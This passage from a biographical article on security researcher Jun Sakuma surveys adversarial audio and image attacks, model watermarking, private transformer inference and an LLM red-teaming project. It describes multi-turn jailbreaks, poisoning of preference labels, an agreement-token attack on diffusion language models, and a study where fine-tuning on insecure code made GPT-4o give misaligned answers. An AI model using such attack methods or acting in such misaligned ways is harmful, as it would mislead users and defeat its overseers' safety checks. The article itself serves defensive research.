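A higher decibel figure means the added sound is quieter relative to the music. At 13.4 dB, it has about a twentieth of the music's power, and at 0.2 dB it has almost as much power as the music. The song needed less added sound than the cello for every phrase, perhaps because the singing already contains some of the speech sounds needed.

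Up to 56% of listeners noticed something, so Yakura and Sakuma's description of the attacks as "almost unnoticeable to humans" is too strong. But the listeners did not recognise it as speech. They blamed the sound quality, and one compared it to a bad Skype call. Nobody could write down the hidden phrase, and when shown a list of eight phrases, most still declined to choose. Across the six clips, 46 people picked a phrase and 6 were right, about what guessing would produce.

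The 100% success rate also needs some care. Yakura and Sakuma played 500 successive versions of each attack and reported one that had worked ten times out of ten in both settings. A version picked for its perfect score will probably do a little worse if played again. The pair used only three phrases because testing each combination took over 18 hours of quiet.

The attack also required full knowledge of DeepSpeech's internal parameters, and they did not try it on a commercial assistant such as Alexa or Siri. The experiment shows that such an attack can work through the air at a distance of half a metre against a known model. This is much more limited than the scenario they imagined, in which an attacker hijacks a business complex's loudspeakers and reaches every phone inside.

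Yakura, Youhei Akimoto and Sakuma did something similar with images in a 2020 paper with "(non-software) bugs" in its title. Sakuma (2022), in *人間から信頼されるAIを目指して* (roughly, "Towards AI that people can trust"), describes the result as an object that looks natural to people but makes a neural network classify the picture as a speed-limit sign.

In the same slides, Sakuma reviewed the defences researchers had tried since 2014 and gave a reason for doubting each one. Training a model on adversarial examples is slow and lowers its accuracy. Stronger attacks had defeated several other defences, including programs that try to detect altered inputs. Certified defences come with a proof that no change up to a certain size can alter the model's answer, but they were slow and limited to small models. Randomized smoothing, which combines a model's answers to many noisy copies of the input, gives a guarantee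 only within a limited range. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) applied this method to speech recognition.

Sakuma developed a certified defence for image retrieval with Kazuya Kakizaki and Kazuto Fukuchi, his co-authors on the private chi-squared test. They presented it in 2023 at WACV, a computer-vision conference. Image retrieval systems return the stored pictures most similar to a query. They produce a ranking instead of a single label, so the defence's guarantee has to cover the ranking.

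### Marking a model so that its owner can recognise it

The team also worked on model theft. A good model is expensive to train, and someone who obtains a copy can sell its answers online without revealing the model. A model watermark is a hidden behaviour trained into a model so that its owner can later show a copy is theirs. According to *WaterMAS* (2024), model watermarking began in 2017 with a method that reads the mark from the model's parameters. But an owner who can only send questions to a suspicious service needs a mark that shows in the answers.

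The usual solution was to train the model on some "key" images with unexpected labels. For example, the owner stamps the word "test" on pictures of ships and trains the model to label them as aeroplanes. If a suspected service also labels stamped ships as aeroplanes, it is probably using the owner's model.

Namba and Sakuma (2019), in *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting*, first showed how a thief could get around this. Ryota Namba was at Tsukuba, and they presented the paper at AsiaCCS, a computer-security conference. Earlier researchers had assumed that the thief would alter the model, usually by pruning, which deletes the smallest weights and then briefly retrains the rest. Namba and Sakuma's thief instead alters the images sent to the model, using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary images. Because the autoencoder tends to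 wipe out stamps and noise, the thief can use it to spot suspicious images and clean them before they reach the model.

The two attacks turned out to complement each other. For key images with a grey "test" stamp, this is the share that still produced the owner's label:

| Images | No attack | After cleaning the images | After pruning the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100% | 99% | 0.3% |
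| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 100% | 39% | 2.5% |
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR10) | 100% | 7% | 57% |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR100) | 100% | 6% | 88% |

None of the nine kinds of key image they tried kept a high score against both attacks on all four data sets.

Their own method uses ordinary training images as keys and changes only the labels. One particular photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", while the model still recognises other dogs. The thief sees only an unlabelled picture of a dog, so has nothing to detect. But the model's memory of these exceptions is fragile, and pruning quickly removes it.

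Exponential weighting makes the memory sturdier. After normal training, the owner replaces each weight θᵢ in a layer by

θᵢ · exp(T|θᵢ|) / maxⱼ exp(T|θⱼ|)

and retrains the model with the key images included. The largest weight in the layer stays as it is, because its fraction equals 1. All the others shrink, and small ones shrink most. Take T = 2, the value in the experiments, and a largest weight of 1.0. A weight of 0.5 becomes 0.5 × e⁻¹, or about 0.18, and a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.1 × e⁻¹·⁸, or about 0.017. The largest weight was ten times as big as the smallest of these and is now sixty times as big. The model therefore has to store what it learns, including the false labels, mainly in its large weights, which pruning leaves alone.

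Namba and Sakuma embedded 30 key images in each model and gave the thief 1% to 10% as much data as the full training set. They scored each watermark by how well it separated a marked model from an unmarked one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. With 20 questions, their method scored 1 against both attacks on all four data sets, and no earlier method did. With five questions, its worst score was about 0.85, for pruned traffic-sign models. Watermarking lowered accuracy by half a point at most, and on two data sets accuracy rose slightly. Pruning lowered the stolen CIFAR10 model's accuracy more, from 92.0% to 82.5%, without removing the watermark.

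These are good results against the attacks of 2019, but the thief in the experiments does not know about exponential weighting. A thief who did could compute the shrunken weights once, save them as ordinary weights and retrain from there. A thief could also train a new model on the stolen model's answers, without copying its weights. The paper tests neither attack, and it compares each marked model with only one unmarked model, so its results can't show how often an innocent company's model would be wrongly identified as stolen.

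In 2022 Sakuma and others studied the same question of ownership for image generators. To tell whether a particular generator had produced a picture, they proposed trying to recover the hidden input that would make the generator produce it.

### Running a transformer on secret text

The team's privacy work moved from statistics to neural networks. In the 2020 poster, Sakuma described a smart speaker that answers its owner without revealing the owner's words to the manufacturer. To be usable, the speaker would have to process ten seconds of speech within ten seconds, using secure multi-party computation. The team had reached that speed for the matrix multiplications in DeepSpeech, which are only part of the computation.

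*Privformer* (Akimoto, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to run a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, when a user has a confidential question and a company does not want to give away its model. Three servers run the model on the question without learning the question, the model or the answer. Only the user gets the answer. The first author is Yoshimasa Akimoto of Tsukuba, and Youhei Akimoto and Sakuma are co-authors. They presented the paper at EuroS&P, a European security conference.

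The servers work on shares of each secret number. With arithmetic that wraps around at 100, for example, the number 5 can be split into 71, 62 and 72, which add up to 205, or 5 after wrapping around. Each share on its own is a random number. To add two secret numbers, the servers add their shares. To multiply them, they must exchange messages, and other operations take many rounds of messages. In the team's measurements, a multiplication took 1.2 milliseconds, an exponential 9.8 and a division (the reciprocal 1/x) 43.8.

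Transformers need a lot of exponentials because of attention, the step in which the network decides how much each word should take from every other word:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per word, and d is the length of a row. The product QKᵀ gives a relevance score for every pair of words. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of every score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials in that row. For 1,024 words, this requires computing over a million exponentials.

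Privformer uses a substitute from earlier work on faster transformers. It multiplies Q and K by a random matrix and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to get new tables Q′ and K′. Attention then becomes, up to a constant, Q′(K′ᵀV). ReLU is somewhat faster than an exponential, at 6.2 milliseconds, but the larger saving comes from the order of multiplication. Softmax has to act on the full table of word pairs before that table can be multiplied by V. Without softmax, the servers can multiply K′ᵀ by V first, which gives a table of 266 by 64 numbers however long the text is. The work therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. At 1,024 words, the new attention was 9.4 times as fast with the servers in one region and needed a twelfth of the communication.

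Results were less encouraging in the full test, in which Akimoto and colleagues ran a transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers on a 64-word sentence. It took 19 minutes with the servers close together, or about 18 seconds a word. With servers in Ohio, Tokyo and London, it took 7.23 hours, or nearly seven minutes a word, because every round of messages had to cross an ocean. The new attention has little benefit at this length and may even be slower than softmax, because each attention step avoids 4,096 exponentials but adds about 34,000 ReLUs. It should be faster on long documents, but for those the team timed only the attention step.

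Other researchers were working on the same problem. *MPCFormer* (2022) reported that BERT, a well-known language model, took about 60 seconds to run under secure computation and less than one second without it. Privformer took 19 minutes, but its decoder runs once for every word it produces, whereas BERT processes a text in one pass. In *Puma*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran LLaMA-7B, a far larger model, which took five minutes to produce a single token, roughly one word.

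Privformer also requires a company to build its model with the new attention, so the company can't simply plug in an existing model that uses softmax. Any two of the three servers could pool their shares and read everything. The timings assume that all three follow the protocol, though the underlying software can also protect against one that cheats. According to Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025), most private-transformer protocols still made the same assumption two years later because protection against cheating adds so much overhead.

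### What he asked of developers

Sakuma explained the reasons for this work in a 2019 University of Tsukuba profile, *AI Security and Privacy*. He said that machine learning that behaves well in the laboratory may not do so in society, because some people will try to misuse it. His lab wanted to keep AI working stably despite such attempts.

He set out a fuller position on 22 April 2021, in a talk to the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA)'s study group on AI governance. According to JDLA's *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #12* (2021), he started by comparing AI with doctors and lawyers. Society holds them to professional ethics through laws, guidelines and their own consciences, because their decisions can change lives. He argued that AI that does such work should meet similar standards.

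He therefore asked developers to do more than match experts' accuracy and obey the law. He wanted their systems to withstand attacks and changes in their surroundings, respect people's right to decide for themselves, protect privacy and treat groups fairly, even if this reduced profit. He also wanted developers not to use data that people hadn't fully agreed to share. When a system made a mistake, he wanted someone to be able to find out why and trace how it happened.

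The threats he named came largely from his own research. Besides the panda, he described music that a speech recogniser mistakes for a command to call a fire engine, and noise that makes an AI give a completely different explanation for its decision. He also warned about personal information leaking out of models, and about hiring systems that prefer men to equally qualified women. He did not expect defenders to stop attackers for good. He argued that communications security had never found a perfect defence, and that AI would be harder to protect because attackers would use AI and defenders would have to do the same.

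The participants mostly accepted the threats but doubted that developers could deal with all of them. Some said that a whole system can carry a different risk from the model inside it. On audio attacks, they noted that a trained student could make an adversarial example, but that phone makers do not give easy access to their speech models. This is consistent with the 2019 study, where the attackers knew everything about DeepSpeech. Others said that businesses put profit ahead of security, which they treat as an afterthought, and that even the largest technology companies struggle to decide how much protection is enough. They suggested starting with the weaknesses most likely to affect the outside world.

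One participant proposed a broad definition of security, in which a bug is any behaviour that departs from what people expect, including unfair or unstable decisions by an AI.

Sakuma's team worked on several of the conditions in his list, and much of its output was not about security in the narrow sense. He classed only four of its 24 main papers in fiscal 2022 as security or privacy. In a paper that year, Sakuma, Tran and others explained image recognition through simple features. Their system identifies a letter as E because it has a line at the bottom, unlike F, a line in the middle, unlike C, and no line on the right, unlike B. A 2023 paper presented a way to limit the number of false features in such explanations. In a test on photographs of faces, the method removed irrelevant reasons, such as a smile, for classifying someone as a man or a woman. Sakuma had already called for similar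 limits on false findings in medical data analysis.

In the 2022 slides, Sakuma also explained why he thought AI needed its own idea of security. An ordinary computer system has integrity if it follows its specification even under attack. A speech recogniser that detects "open the door" in a cello suite meets this definition, because its output follows exactly from its parameters. Sakuma proposed that an AI has integrity if it judges as a person would, even under attack. But nobody can write a specification of human judgement to check a model against. He left open how to connect the world of rules, where specifications are possible, with the world of images and sounds, which only neural networks can handle.

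## Return to Tokyo: testing language models for misalignment, 2023 to 2026

Sakuma returned to Tokyo Tech in April 2023, fourteen years after leaving it for Tsukuba. He set up a new laboratory on the Ookayama campus, which became part of Science Tokyo in the October 2024 merger. In September 2025 the website of his group, Sakuma Lab, listed him as a professor at both Science Tokyo and Tsukuba and as team leader at RIKEN AIP, and several of his students and postdoctoral researchers worked for both the laboratory and the RIKEN team. Alongside his earlier subjects, the laboratory studies copyright protection for AI models and the security of language models.

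Since fiscal 2024 Sakuma has led a national project, "Red Teaming Framework for Misalignment of Large Language Models", which is due to run until fiscal 2029. The Japanese government funds it through the K Program, which supports technologies important to economic security. According to JST's *人工知能（AI）が浸透するデータ駆動型の経済社会に必要なAIセキュリティ技術の確立* (roughly, "Establishing the AI security technology that a data-driven society needs"), the AI security theme has a budget of up to about 2.5 billion yen. Sakuma's project shares this budget with others on subjects such as AI hardware and the spread of fake information. According to the Cabinet Office's outline of the same title, the government is funding this work because researchers worldwide do not yet understand the weaknesses of AI systems well enough.

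### Testing a model that somebody else built

The project addresses a problem that arises when organizations adapt existing language models. For example, a company might download a model, train it further on its own customer-service records and release it for public use. The company did not choose the original training data and may have nobody who knows how to attack a model. The JST K Program's *Red Teaming Framework for Misalignment of Large Language Models* says that evaluating the risks of such a model "on one's own is not easy".

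The original developer's safety tests may not help much, because further training can change a model in unexpected ways. Jan Betley of Truthful AI and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial programming tasks to write insecure code, which it then did more than 80% of the time. The altered model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues used deliberately bad training data, so ordinary customer records may well do less damage, but the company in the example would have to test its own version to find out.

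Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. Japan's AI Safety Institute already publishes a guide to red-teaming methods for organisations that want to run such tests. Sakuma's project is building a shared system that would run them for the developer. JST K Program's *Red Teaming Framework (RTF)* describes four steps:

1. The evaluator chooses a model and the conditions of the test. The model can run on local machines or on another company's server.
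2. The framework sends it ordinary test questions and adversarial prompts.
3. It judges the answers for misalignment.
4. It displays the results by category on a dashboard.

Running every model through the same process should make their results comparable. The project defines misalignment as behaviour that departs from human expectations and ethics, and it starts with six types:

| Type | What the model does |
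|---|---|
| Misinformation | States something contrary to fact |
| Harmful information | Gives information that may help with dangerous or illegal acts |
| Discrimination | Produces discriminatory or biased content |
| Instruction violation | Breaks the instructions in the prompt |
| Licence violation | Reproduces or uses protected content against its licence |
| Leak of personal information | Reveals personal details from its training data |

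Sakuma had already studied discrimination and data leaks at Tsukuba. Leaks can be much easier to verify. An evaluator with the training data can check whether it contains a leaked address, but reasonable people may disagree about whether a joke is discriminatory.

The adversarial prompts fall into two categories. Jailbreaks are meant to get a model past its safety training, and prompt injections slip an attacker's instructions into the material that the model reads. A test needs many varieties of each, because a model that resists one may still be vulnerable to others. In a 2026 paper, Ragib Amin Nihal, Rui Wen, Kazuhiro Nakadai and Sakuma tested twelve language models with jailbreaks that develop over several turns of a conversation, using five patterns of conversation and ten kinds of harm. Each model had its own weak points, though models from the same family tended to fail in similar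 ways, and a defence against one pattern did not protect against the others.

### Two sets of Japanese data

In 2022 Sakuma had called for AI to judge as a person would, but nobody can write a specification of human judgement, so the new project collects examples instead. According to JST K Program's *Data Foundation*, people write each item of the evaluation data by hand, in Japanese. They write inputs that a model should answer correctly and inputs likely to provoke misalignment, with example responses to both. They then mark where a response goes wrong and explain why.

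An example from Naoaki Okazaki, one of Sakuma's partners, shows how this might work. In his *大規模言語モデルの技術的特質と安全性対策* (2026; roughly, "Technical characteristics and safety measures of large language models"), a user asks whose portrait is on the new 10,000-yen note. One answer is Yukichi Fukuzawa, and the better one is Eiichi Shibusawa, whose portrait is on the notes issued since July 2024. Okazaki uses the pair to explain how developers train a model to prefer one answer to another. In evaluation data, an annotator would mark Fukuzawa's name as the error and give the change of notes as the reason. Such data also need updating, since "Fukuzawa" was the right answer until 2024.

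The questions that a model should answer matter too, because a model that refused everything would never say anything harmful. According to Okazaki, models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The difficult cases lie near the boundary between the two. One set of industry guidelines he quotes allows a model to write a violent murder scene for a horror novel but not to add that it would be fun to try in real life.

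The adversarial data, by contrast, consist mainly of programs that generate attack prompts during the test. This is better than a fixed list, because a developer could train a model to refuse exactly the prompts on the list. The project also keeps its item counts, evaluation procedures and choice of attack algorithms off its website so that nobody can use them to evade the tests. This is sensible, but it leaves outsiders little basis for judging how much a good score means. They would especially need to know how often the automatic judge is wrong, which the project could estimate by comparing the judge's verdicts with the annotators' on the hand-marked examples.

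Other Japanese researchers have published their safety data. Satoshi Sekine's *大規模言語モデルにおける安全性の実現* (2025; roughly, "Achieving safety in large language models") describes 1,800 manually written questions and answers, some on topics particularly sensitive in Japan. According to *AnswerCarefully* (2025), the paper on that data set, RIKEN AIP helped create the first version. Sakuma's project plans to add the marked errors and the live attacks.

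The early deliverables were modest. In his annual report to JST for fiscal 2024, Sakuma lists the following:

| Part of the project | Work by March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Computing | Began buying one server with eight NVIDIA B200 processors |
| Evaluation data | Wrote guidelines for annotating misinformation and ran a trial with an annotation company |
| Adversarial data | Built a database of research on attacks from nine major conferences and designed a process for choosing which attacks to implement |
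| Framework | Discussed the system's design and considered specifications for a tender |

Of the nine conferences, three were on AI and machine learning, two on language processing and four on security. All of this work was preparation, and the report lists no tests of actual models. The project's website describes the framework as still in development.

### The partners

JST K Program's *Members* lists the researchers by group but not by task, though their fields suggest their roles. At Science Tokyo, Okazaki and Yuki Arase specialize in natural language processing, which the project needs for writing and judging text. Rio Yokota works on high-performance computing, and one of the project's five goals is a computing environment that can train and evaluate the latest models. Satoshi Hara of the University of Electro-Communications leads a second group. He is known for work on explaining machine-learning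 models, which fits the goal of finding out why misalignment arises. The other three goals are to detect misalignment, test models against attacks, and prevent misalignment by building safer models.

Youhei Akimoto and Kazuto Fukuchi, Sakuma's longtime co-authors, take part in this work from Tsukuba. Akimoto has moved from optimisation to the training that makes language models follow human preferences, in which people compare pairs of answers and label the better one. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2026), Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, including Akimoto, studied how many labels a dishonest annotator would have to reverse to steer a model. They treated this as an optimisation problem and found attacks that needed fewer reversals than existing ones.

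Fukuchi still works on fairness. In a 2025 paper, he proved that, under certain conditions, adjusting an ordinary predictor's outputs after training can be as accurate as any fair method. The 2012 prejudice remover instead built fairness into training.

### Faulty answers and unintended aims

In AI safety research, "misalignment" often means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Sakuma's project uses the word for faulty output, whatever the cause. A model that gives the wrong dose of a medicine because of a mistake in its training data is misaligned in his sense, even if it has no aims of its own. Because the framework evaluates answers, it would miss an unintended aim that did not affect them during the test.

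The experiment by Betley and colleagues falls between the two meanings. The evidence was faulty output, but the faults spread far beyond the training task, which suggests that something more general in the model had changed. Sakuma's project might contribute here if Hara's group and others can trace bad answers to their causes.

Sakuma does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI systems with aims of their own. His closest statement, in the RIKEN summary, is that AI must not harm people against its designers' intent. That would cover harm from an unintended aim, but also harm from an accident or an attack. The keywords of a February 2026 survey of AI risk technology by JST, which funds him, include AI alignment and "scalable oversight", the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check.

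### Making a model useless to copy

Some of the group's recent papers deal with other risks of openly available models. One is model merging, in which a person combines two models by doing arithmetic on their weights. Suppose that two companies start from the same pretrained model and train it further, one to read house numbers and the other to recognise cars. A free-rider can add both sets of changes to the original:

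θ_merged = θ_pre + λ [(θ₁ − θ_pre) + (θ₂ − θ_pre)]

Here θ stands for the weights and λ controls how much of the changes to add. The merged model can often do both tasks, and the free-rider has paid for almost no training. A watermark, as in Sakuma's 2019 work with Namba, would at best reveal the copying afterwards. In *Disrupting Model Merging* (2025), Wei, Yu and Sakuma tried to make the merged model useless from the start.

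Their method relies on the fact that very different weights can compute the same thing. Take a tiny network with two hidden units. For an input of 1, the units produce 4 and 1, and the output layer multiplies these by 5 and 1 and adds them:

4 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 21

If the owner swaps the two units along with their output weights, the sum is 1 × 1 + 4 × 5, which is still 21. But if someone averages the weights of the original and swapped networks, both units produce 2.5 and both output weights are 3. The sum is then 2.5 × 3 + 2.5 × 3 = 15, instead of the correct 21.

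Wei and colleagues shuffle the units throughout a model in this way, choosing the order that moves its weights as far as possible from the pretrained ones. In the attention layers, they multiply some weights by random numbers and divide the matching weights by the same numbers. This again leaves the output unchanged, so legitimate users should notice no difference.

They tested this on image classifiers trained for seven tasks. Merging an unprotected house-number model with a car model gave 97.2% accuracy on house numbers and 67.5% on cars. With the house-number model protected, these figures fell to 10.5% and 0.6%. With ten digits, guessing would achieve about 10%. The method was less effective on Llama 2, a language model, when the free-rider merged only the small add-on weights that some developers train in place of the whole model. In that case, protection reduced the merged model's accuracy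 at recognising emotions from 96.1% to 52.7%, compared with a drop from 97.6% to 21.4% when the free-rider merged all the weights.

Wei and colleagues also tested the defence against a free-rider who knows about it and can use the public pretrained model to help undo the shuffle. To counter this, they set a random 10% of the weights to zero, which lowered the house-number model's own accuracy from 97.5% to 96.3%.

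| Owner's defence | Free-rider's approach | Accuracy of merged model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary merging | 84.1% |
| Shuffling and scaling | Ordinary merging | 7.1% |
| Shuffling and scaling | Undoes the changes first | 80.3% |
| The same, with 10% of weights removed | Undoes the changes first | 64.4% |
| The same, with 10% of weights removed | Trains a new model on the protected model's answers | 82.3% |

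The basic defence stops only a free-rider who doesn't recognise it. Removing weights helps, but 64.4% may still be good enough for some purposes. Wei and colleagues dismiss the last approach as impractical because it costs more than fine-tuning the pretrained model on the task directly. This argument is less convincing when labels are the main expense, because the free-rider needs only unlabelled examples, which the protected model can label.

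Later work has made the defence look weaker still. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that also uses the pretrained model as a guide. It reports that the attack consistently defeated defences of this kind, even when the attacker did not know which one the owner had used. The paper also proposes a different defence, which trains the model away from its pretrained weights.

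### Correcting a score after the questions have leaked

A developer choosing between outside models will probably look at their benchmark scores. These mean little if the test questions were in the training data. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, created the problem deliberately to measure it. They trained one copy of a model on general instructions and another on the same kind of material plus some benchmark questions, each repeated up to five times. With three repetitions, the model Mistral scored as follows:

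| Test questions | TruthfulQA: clean copy | TruthfulQA: leaked copy | MMLU: clean copy | MMLU: leaked copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leaked questions themselves | 28.7% | 97.6% | 45.1% | 89.2% |
| Leaked in reworded form | 24.9% | 97.1% | 43.4% | 87.5% |
| Other questions from the same benchmark | 26.9% | 86.1% | 40.6% | 47.5% |

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and MMLU covers many academic subjects. Rewording the questions gave almost no protection.

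Removing suspicious questions makes the test different from the one other models took, and some leaked questions will slip through. Chai and colleagues therefore keep all the questions and alter how the model processes them. A language model first turns words into lists of numbers, e(x). A small second network adds a correction δ(x) to these numbers, with a strict limit on its size. During training, it learns corrections that bring the model's answers closer to those of a less contaminated reference model, usually the version from before fine-tuning:

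minimise KL( f(e(x) + δ(x)) ‖ f_ref(e(x)) ), with every entry of δ(x) between −ζ and ζ

KL measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and ζ is the limit on that difference. Sakuma had used small, bounded changes of this sort to fool a speech recogniser, but here they are meant to stop a model from relying on memory.

An earlier method, TED, samples many answers and adjusts for signs of memorisation. On the leaked questions, TED left Mistral's TruthfulQA score too high, at 53.5%, but lowered its MMLU score to 22.4%, half the clean copy's score. Chai and colleagues report that their method removes much of the inflation with little harm to performance on clean questions.

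The method needs access to the model's internals and a suitable earlier version, so it cannot correct the score of a closed commercial model. If fine-tuning has taught a model the subject, making it answer more like the earlier version could also remove real knowledge along with the memorised answers. The clean copies in these experiments had only general training, so they are a poor test of this risk.

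### Private records, shared models and lymphoma

The group also continues to work on privacy. Many chatbots look up documents before answering, and in a hospital those documents might be patient records. Adding noise to each answer gives differential privacy, but the privacy losses add up. By the simplest accounting, 100 answers with ε = 0.1 each give a total of ε = 10. The probability of a given set of answers can then differ by a factor of up to e¹⁰, about 22,000, depending on whether one patient's record is included, so the method guarantees very little. In 2026, Junki Mori, Kazuya Kakizaki, Taiki Miyagawa and Sakuma proposed using a language model to write a set of artificial records once, under differential privacy. The chatbot can consult these records any number of times without further privacy loss. In their experiments, this worked better than the leading private methods.

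Sakuma leads a JST project on federated foundation models from 2025 to 2028, returning to the problem of his earliest privacy papers. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model while each keeps its own data. The project aims to make large models trained this way more robust by generating synthetic data.

Sakuma also holds a 46.8 million yen KAKENHI grant, from 2023 to 2028, to study attacks on AI through the causal structure of classification. A classifier may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass that usually appears behind them, even though grass is not what makes an animal a cow. An attacker may be able to exploit that kind of reliance.

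The laboratory works with outside medical researchers to apply explainable AI to diagnosing malignant lymphoma from tissue samples. Sakuma is also a co-investigator in a 2021–2026 JST project on making AI-generated hypotheses reliable enough for medicine.

### RIKEN and machines that move

After years in RIKEN AIP's group on AI in society, Sakuma's team now belongs to the Physical Intelligence Group, one of the centre's three main research groups. Its work still extends well beyond physical systems. In his poster for fiscal 2025, Sakuma reports a weakness in diffusion language models, which produce many words in parallel and refine them over several steps. If a single word of agreement appears partway through the answer to a harmful request, even a safety-trained model may go on to comply. In the team's tests, this raised the attack success rate from 2.0% to 17.3%. Shojiro Yamabe, one of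 Sakuma's students, and others developed a training method called Recovery Alignment that made the models substantially more resistant.

The team's work on driving fits well in the new group. Tatsuya Mori, a visiting scientist on the team, and others studied lidar, which measures distances with laser light. They found that a false shadow in the readings can make a detection system report an object that isn't there, and they proposed a defence. Science Tokyo's profile of Sakuma lists a 42.4-million-yen grant, which ran from 2022 to March 2025, for research on such attacks against automated driving.

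In 2026 RIKEN AIP advertised for a researcher to join the team and work on the security of embodied AI, which acts through a physical body such as a robot. The advertisement mentions vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. The post is on the Ookayama campus, where Sakuma has his laboratory.
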